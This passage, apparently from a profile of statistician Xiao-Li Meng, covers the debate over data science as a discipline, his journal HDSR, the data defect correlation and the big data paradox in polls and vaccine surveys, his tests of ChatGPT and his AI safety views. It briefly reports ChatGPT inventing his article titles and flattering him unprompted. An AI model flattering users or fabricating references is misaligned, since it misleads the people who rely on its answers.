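University departments concentrated on modelling, he wrote, although practitioners spend more of their time on preparation and exploration.

The last area is the strongest justification for a discipline, because no other field is responsible for its questions. A biologist wants to know whether one analysis of one experiment is right, but somebody also needs to study how thousands of scientists analyse their data and how changing their methods would affect the reliability of their results. Donoho took from Tukey the idea that a tool's real effectiveness depends on the chance that people use it, multiplied by the chance that it works when they do. If a tenth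 of analysts use a method that works 90% of the time, it scores 9%. If half of them use a method that works 60% of the time, it scores 30%, so the less reliable method may do more good.

Meng objects to treating data science as a single discipline mainly because it is hard to name a field in which it is irrelevant. This does not refute Donoho, because statistics is also useful almost everywhere and still has its own departments, including the one Meng chaired for eight years. Meng's argument is stronger on privacy and on the fairness and accountability of algorithms, which he regards as largely a job for legal scholars and philosophers. None of Donoho's six areas is devoted to these questions, so a department that hired to cover the six could easily neglect them.

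Still, Meng's comparison with science is compatible with what Donoho wanted. A school of science contains a physics department, and a school of data science could contain a department that studies data analysis itself, alongside lawyers, philosophers and others who work on the rest of the field. Meng's argument is persuasive against treating a single department as sufficient, but less persuasive against having such a department at all.

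The two men largely agreed about teaching. Donoho described the usual master's degree as a compromise that removes some statistics to make room for databases, or the reverse, with no long-term direction. Meng said he could tell from a curriculum which species of dinosaur had put its weight on it, meaning whether statisticians, computer scientists or engineers had designed it. He accepted such programmes as a stopgap, and Harvard had created one while he was dean. He wanted students to learn philosophical thinking and practical judgement as well as analysis, including what he calls "principled corner-cutting", which means choosing approximations that need fewer sacrifices as more time and money become available.

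Donoho later published *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) in Meng's journal. He argued that data science had matured over the previous decade because researchers could share data and code so easily that others could build on their work almost immediately. He credited data scientists in many disciplines, some of which had made little use of AI. This is compatible with his earlier case for data science as a discipline, but the practice he describes grew up across many fields at once, much as Meng would expect.

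Porcu, El Moukari and colleagues (2025) challenged Meng more directly in *Data Science*, arguing that data science is both a discipline and a "natural" ecosystem. They read Meng as saying that data science takes too many skills to be a discipline, and respond that no one person should be expected to have them all. They divide the work by five kinds of complexity, such as causality and ethics, and five phases, from capturing data to communicating results. From the 25 combinations, they derive smaller tasks for "data agents", who may be people or machines. They use "data scientist" to mean the whole organised group.

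This is a reasonable answer to the problem of skills, although it gives "data scientist" a meaning that few people who hold the job would recognise. Their case for "natural" is weaker. They define it as existing in nature and not entirely caused by humans or machines, yet they also cite the philosopher Sabina Leonelli's view that there is no such thing as raw data, and the information scientist Christine Borgman's view that data are representations rather than natural objects. If people have to decide what to record and how, "artificial" is the better word. Porcu and colleagues also separate an essential core from the versions of data science that develop within medicine, finance and other fields, and they call only the core a discipline. This removes most of their disagreement with Meng, who was describing the whole.

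### What the journal became

HDSR soon began to publish groups of articles on one subject. In December 2020 it ran 12 articles on reproducibility and replicability, following a National Academies report to Congress on why so many scientific results are hard to repeat (Lab Manager, 2020). It has since covered generative AI and digital twins, among other subjects. In his 2023 newsletter, Meng announced new columns on data ethics, reproducibility and philosophy, which would bring the total to ten. That summer Harvard ran a course that used the journal's articles to introduce students to data science. Its title, *Data science: An artificial ecosystem* (2023), came from Meng's first editorial.

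The Harvard Data Science Initiative announced in *Harvard Data Science Review wins PROSE award* that the journal had won a PROSE Award, which the Association of American Publishers gives for scholarly publishing. According to Wikipedia's article *Harvard Data Science Review*, this was the 2021 award for best new journal. The same article gives the journal's 2024 impact factor as 2.5, which means that papers from the previous two years were cited an average of 2.5 times that year.

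In 2019 Meng told Guthrie that he wanted HDSR to become, within five years, what Science and Nature are for science, but for data science. It is cited far less than either journal. But citations are a poor measure of the part of HDSR that is meant to be a magazine, since a column on baseball may have many readers who never cite it.

The podcast is aimed at those readers. By mid-2023 it had more than 27 episodes and 60,000 downloads. It was still running in October 2026 and had released ten episodes so far that year, on subjects from dating apps to the 1976 blind tasting in which California wines beat French ones. According to the Harvard Data Science Review podcast page, Meng and Liberty Vittert Capito hosted the 1 October episode, in which a CBS News polling director and a political scientist discussed why election polls have become harder to conduct. Meng remains the journal's editor-in-chief.

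## His views on data quality and generative AI

An agency seeking help with quality control once asked Meng whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it. Statisticians would say the answer depends on how unrepresentative the records are, and Meng (2018) quantified that dependence in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

### The data defect correlation

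Suppose a dataset covers a share f of a population. Give each person in the population a 1 if they are in the dataset and a 0 if they aren't. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between these ones and zeros and the quantity of interest. If rich people tend to skip an income survey, ρ is negative. The error of the sample average is

sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

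where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

The proof starts from the sample average, which equals each person's value times their 1 or 0, averaged over the population and divided by f. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of the quantity with the ones and zeros, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula. The formula is exact and assumes only that the recorded answers are true.

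Random sampling keeps ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N in a population of N people. It can be larger when people decide for themselves whether to respond.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, and imagined a tied race in which Trump's supporters were slightly less willing to respond. If 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters respond and 105 of every 10,000 other voters do, the polls give Trump 95 out of 200, or 47.5%, instead of the true 50%. In the formula, f is 0.01, σ is 0.5 and ρ is about −0.005, so the error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about −2.5 percentage points.

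By this measure, the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, which has a standard error of 2.5 points. The effective sample size is more than 99.98% smaller than the actual one. A pollster who treated the responses as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.07 points, when it should be 5. Meng named this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

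*Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called his answers shocking even to experts. Some of the shock comes from the units. A gap of 0.1 percentage points in response rates sounds trivial, but only 1% of people respond, so Trump's supporters in the example are nearly a tenth less likely to respond than everyone else. Meng expected the objection that this gap is large, and tried one ten times smaller. The responses were then as informative as a random sample of 40,000, with a margin of error of half a point, still too wide for a very close race. Collecting more responses doesn't help if the reluctance stays the same. If Trump's supporters are a tenth less willing to respond, the polls put him at 47.5% whether they reach 23,000 people or 2.3 million.

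The 2.3 million responses are hypothetical, but Meng took the correlation from real data. Nobody can calculate ρ from a sample alone, because everyone in the sample responded. After an election the true result is known, so Meng compared the votes in each state with the answers of 35,829 confirmed voters in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. The state correlations centred on zero for Clinton's supporters and close to −0.005 for Trump's, almost all of which were negative.

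The usual 95% confidence intervals should have contained nearly all of the 51 results for each candidate (50 states and Washington DC). They contained 26 for Clinton and three for Trump, in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, which all have few voters. Measured in standard errors, the misses for Trump grew with the number of voters in a state, at close to the √N rate that the formula predicts when ρ stays fixed. At a correlation of 0.005, a poll in California could be wrong by more than 18 standard errors and one in Oklahoma, with a tenth of the turnout, by about 6. If both polls reach the same share of voters, the error in percentage points need not be larger in California, but the Californian poll has more responses and therefore a smaller standard error.

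These results are a poor guide to how good the published forecasts were, because Meng deliberately left the responses unweighted. Pollsters give extra weight to groups that respond less, and he notes that weighting would have improved Clinton's intervals a lot. The −0.005 may also reflect people who told the survey they were undecided and then voted for Trump, which is a different problem from not responding.

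Meng also used the formula to answer a version of the agency's question, comparing a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to records covering 80% of the population. The records give the smaller error unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. Meng supposed that non-response had made the survey's ρ five times what random sampling would give for US voters. The records would then have the smaller error if their ρ was below 0.0068. Every correlation he saw in the election data was smaller than that, so he would trust the records. If they covered only half the population, the limit would fall to 0.0034, and he would no longer be confident in them.

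### The vaccine surveys

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a second test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the vaccinations that surveys were used to estimate. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, a 2021 Nature paper that Meng co-wrote with Bradley, Kuriwaki and others, examined estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose between 9 January and 19 May 2021. The estimates came from two very large surveys, one run through Facebook and one by the Census Bureau. An earlier version, *Are We There Yet?* (2021), compared them with a much smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos.

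By the end of May the Facebook survey put uptake at 70% and the CDC at 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* gives the error of the small poll. The last column below uses Meng's approach to work out how large a random sample would typically be that far off:

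| Survey | Responses | Overestimate | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points | about 9 people |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points | about 13 people |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | 5 points | about 100 people |

In their first draft, Bradley and colleagues wrote that the larger the survey, the further its estimate was from the benchmark. That is true of these three surveys, but three are too few to establish a rule, and they differed in design as well as size. Cheap ways of finding people cause bias and often produce larger samples, but the larger size doesn't itself cause the bias.

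Later studies support the warning. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a Facebook-based survey in India, with a median of 25,000 responses, and a designed survey with 2,700. The Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 37% on average, even with weighting, while the smaller survey overestimated it by 14%. The direction of the error is harder to predict. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 and found that 24 significantly overestimated vaccination, but seven of the eight earliest underestimated it. An analyst who estimated ρ from one survey and used it to correct another could therefore make the second survey's estimate less accurate.

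Statisticians usually treat data as the input to an analysis. In his commentary *Enhancing (publications on) data quality*, Meng (2021) asked them to treat data as products too, and so to study how people make them.

### Trying out ChatGPT

The 2018 formula measures the error of an average, and Meng wrote that extending it to other kinds of estimate was an open problem. It does not carry over directly to generative AI, because a chatbot's reply is not an estimate of a population average. With chatbots, Meng used the older habit of checking an answer against something he already knew.

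In February 2023, Meng asked ChatGPT for a plan to raise money for HDSR. He reported in his column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (Meng, 2023) that it immediately produced eight steps. None was new to him, but he knew of no human strategist who could have written the list so fast. He concluded that the technology would replace some jobs, as calculators had replaced the abacus, and that only the number was uncertain.

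Meng then gave ChatGPT a harder task, which was to shorten a list of eight maxims about data analysis that he and his co-authors had written for an astrophysics journal. His doctoral students had reviewed an anonymized draft and recommended rejection, mainly because eight was too many. ChatGPT immediately cut the list to four but dropped the maxim about computation, which Meng considers critical and often overlooked. It also praised, unprompted, his pun about its "artificial heart". The praise moved him, and he thought a machine's ability to move him was worth discussing.

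Meng worried that almost everyone was in the "deep dark" about the science behind ChatGPT, so nobody could be sure it would not seriously harm society. He compared this harm to a stroke, which most people never have but which is still worth preventing.

Meng tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by asking them for representative articles of his, so he could check every answer himself. In March, GPT-3.5 listed four, all invented but with plausible titles. On 20 August it listed five, of which four were real. GPT-4, the more advanced model, listed six and gave the wrong authors for four. One of these was a comparison of software packages by the statisticians Horton and Lipsitz, which it credited to Meng and Rubin. Meng pointed out that none of his titles contained the word "software", and suggested that a model has trouble learning what is missing because it is trained on what exists.

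A few prompts to two models can't show that newer models are less accurate, or how accurate the models of late 2026 are, and he called the experiment playful. But his wider concern doesn't depend on those error rates. Checking a reference is usually easy, but the risk grows when people use a chatbot to explore a subject they don't know, and false text that nobody catches may end up in the training data of later models.

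He still opposed bans, which he thought would work about as well as telling a teenager not to watch an R-rated film. He preferred to study the technology and steer it, and he joined a summer reading group on generative AI that his colleague Lucas Janson started. He wrote that the goal of AI should be to amplify human intelligence rather than replace it.

HDSR made AI a regular subject. Meng's *Data Science and Engineering With Human in the Loop, Behind the Loop* (2023) appeared in April, his *AI (Agnostic and Independent) Data Science* (2023) in July, and a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, *The Intelligence and Rationality of AI and Humans* (2023), in October. The journal's first open call for papers was for a special issue on generative AI. The issue shared its title, *Future Shock*, with a May 2024 article by Leslie and Meng (2024). Meng's *From COVID-19 to GPT-4o* (2024)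 looked back on HDSR's first five years that August, and *AI Has Won Nobel Prizes in Hard Science* (2024) followed in October.

### Statisticians and black boxes

By 2025 Meng was worried about his profession. The year before, he had taken part in a three-hour webinar that drew about 1,000 people, which Lin, Cai and colleagues (2025) wrote up for HDSR in *Statistics and AI*. In another column, *If Statistics Must Die... Let It Go Out with All Its Styles*, Meng (2025) argued that AI depends on statistical reasoning and cannot replace it, so the subject will last as long as people do, but the profession might not. He wrote that statisticians complain that others keep reinventing their wheels, but few of them deliver "meals on wheels", meaning solutions that reach people as fast as those of computer scientists. He wanted his colleagues to help make decisions and build consensus as well as fit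 models.

He developed this in his fullest recent statement on AI, an interview with Xun Chen, who leads the statisticians at the drug company AbbVie. A newsletter published the interview in summer 2025, and Amstat News reprinted it as Chen (2026), in *Statistician 2.0*.

Meng does not object to black boxes, systems that people use without understanding how they work. He uses a computer without knowing how all its hardware works, and most drivers could not explain an engine, but users know basic precautions, such as not pouring water on a laptop. He worries about AI's scale and speed. Someone who misuses an appliance loses some money or gets a minor injury and learns from it, but a powerful AI system can instantly make irreversible mistakes on a massive scale.

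The comparison with cars is incomplete. Drivers don't understand engines, but the engineers who design them do and can tell drivers what to avoid. Meng complained in 2023 that hardly anyone understood the science behind ChatGPT. If even a system's makers can't fully explain it, nobody can give its users a complete list of what to avoid. The opacity therefore matters as well as the scale, because it makes irreversible mistakes harder to foresee.

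Meng's remedy is to bring to AI the safety culture of chemistry and biology laboratories, where people follow strict rules that seem excessive on most days because they exist to prevent rare disasters. He also wants developers to build safeguards alongside their products, as a country that builds missiles needs missile defences, and he lists tools to detect, audit and interpret what AI systems do. These proposals are sensible but still an outline, because he doesn't say which rules should come first or who would stop a company that ignored them. Laboratories also developed many of their rules after accidents that stayed in one building, and by Meng's own account AI may not allow that kind of learning.

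He thinks statisticians should do much of this work. He admits that they would probably never have thought of large language models, and could not have built them on the same scale if they had. But he says computer scientists often need help with uncertainty, combining evidence, and knowing when a method is dangerous. He pictures a centre with two directors, a statistician and a computer scientist. He warned Chen that it would backfire if statisticians came in merely to claim territory. He made the same case for mixed teams when he founded HDSR.

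His best example is the US Census Bureau, which had economists to build its models but asked him to judge whether their work was sound. The example supports only part of his proposal, because he could judge the work freely only as someone who had not built it. A statistician who helps lead a product from the start will spot problems earlier but also have a stake in its success. An AI company that followed Meng's advice would still need someone outside the team to check the result.

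### Is brute force unsustainable?

Meng told Chen that developers had trained large models by brute force, with enormous datasets, parameter counts and computing power, and that people were coming to see this as unsustainable. He cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had shocked investors by performing well with apparently modest resources. He was not surprised, because he thought rich companies had had little reason to think hard about efficiency.

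Since then the largest technology companies have kept increasing their spending on chips and data centres. This doesn't refute Meng, because he gave no date, but his claim looks wrong as a description of what companies had come to believe by 2025. DeepSeek showed that a developer could train a good model with less waste, and a company that learns to do so can spend the savings on a bigger model. Statisticians may well be right that AI needs more efficient methods, but those methods could let companies rely on brute force for longer.

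### Averaging regressions

When data are too large to process at once, analysts split them into chunks, run a regression on each and average the slopes. Meng told Chen that this gives a "highly biased" answer, and that analysts should instead add up the quantities used to calculate the slope from all the chunks and divide once at the end.

The simplest case is a line through the origin, whose slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². Suppose these sums are 30 and 10 in the first chunk, and 180 and 90 in the second. The slopes are 3 and 2, and their average is 2.5. Meng's method gives (30 + 180)/(10 + 90), or 2.1, which is exactly the slope for all the data together. It gives the second chunk more weight because that chunk has more information about the slope.

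But if the linear model is correct, the average of the two slopes isn't biased, because each chunk's slope is right on average. It is only less precise than Meng's method, with a standard error of 0.17 instead of 0.10 if the random errors in y have a variance of 1. With many similar chunks, the difference nearly disappears.

Bias does appear in ridge regression, a common machine learning method that shrinks estimates towards zero to make them more stable. Here it adds a penalty, say 10, to the bottom of each fraction. If the true slope is 2, the first chunk gives 1.0 on average and the second 1.8, so averaging them gives 1.4. Combining the sums first and applying the penalty once gives 1.82. Averaging applies the full penalty to each small chunk, and adding more chunks of the same size would not remove the bias.

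Meng's advice is therefore right for both kinds of regression, but his reason holds only for the second. Logistic regression is harder because its estimates from small chunks are biased even without a penalty, so averaging them can also be misleading, and no equally short list of sums would reproduce the answer from the full data.
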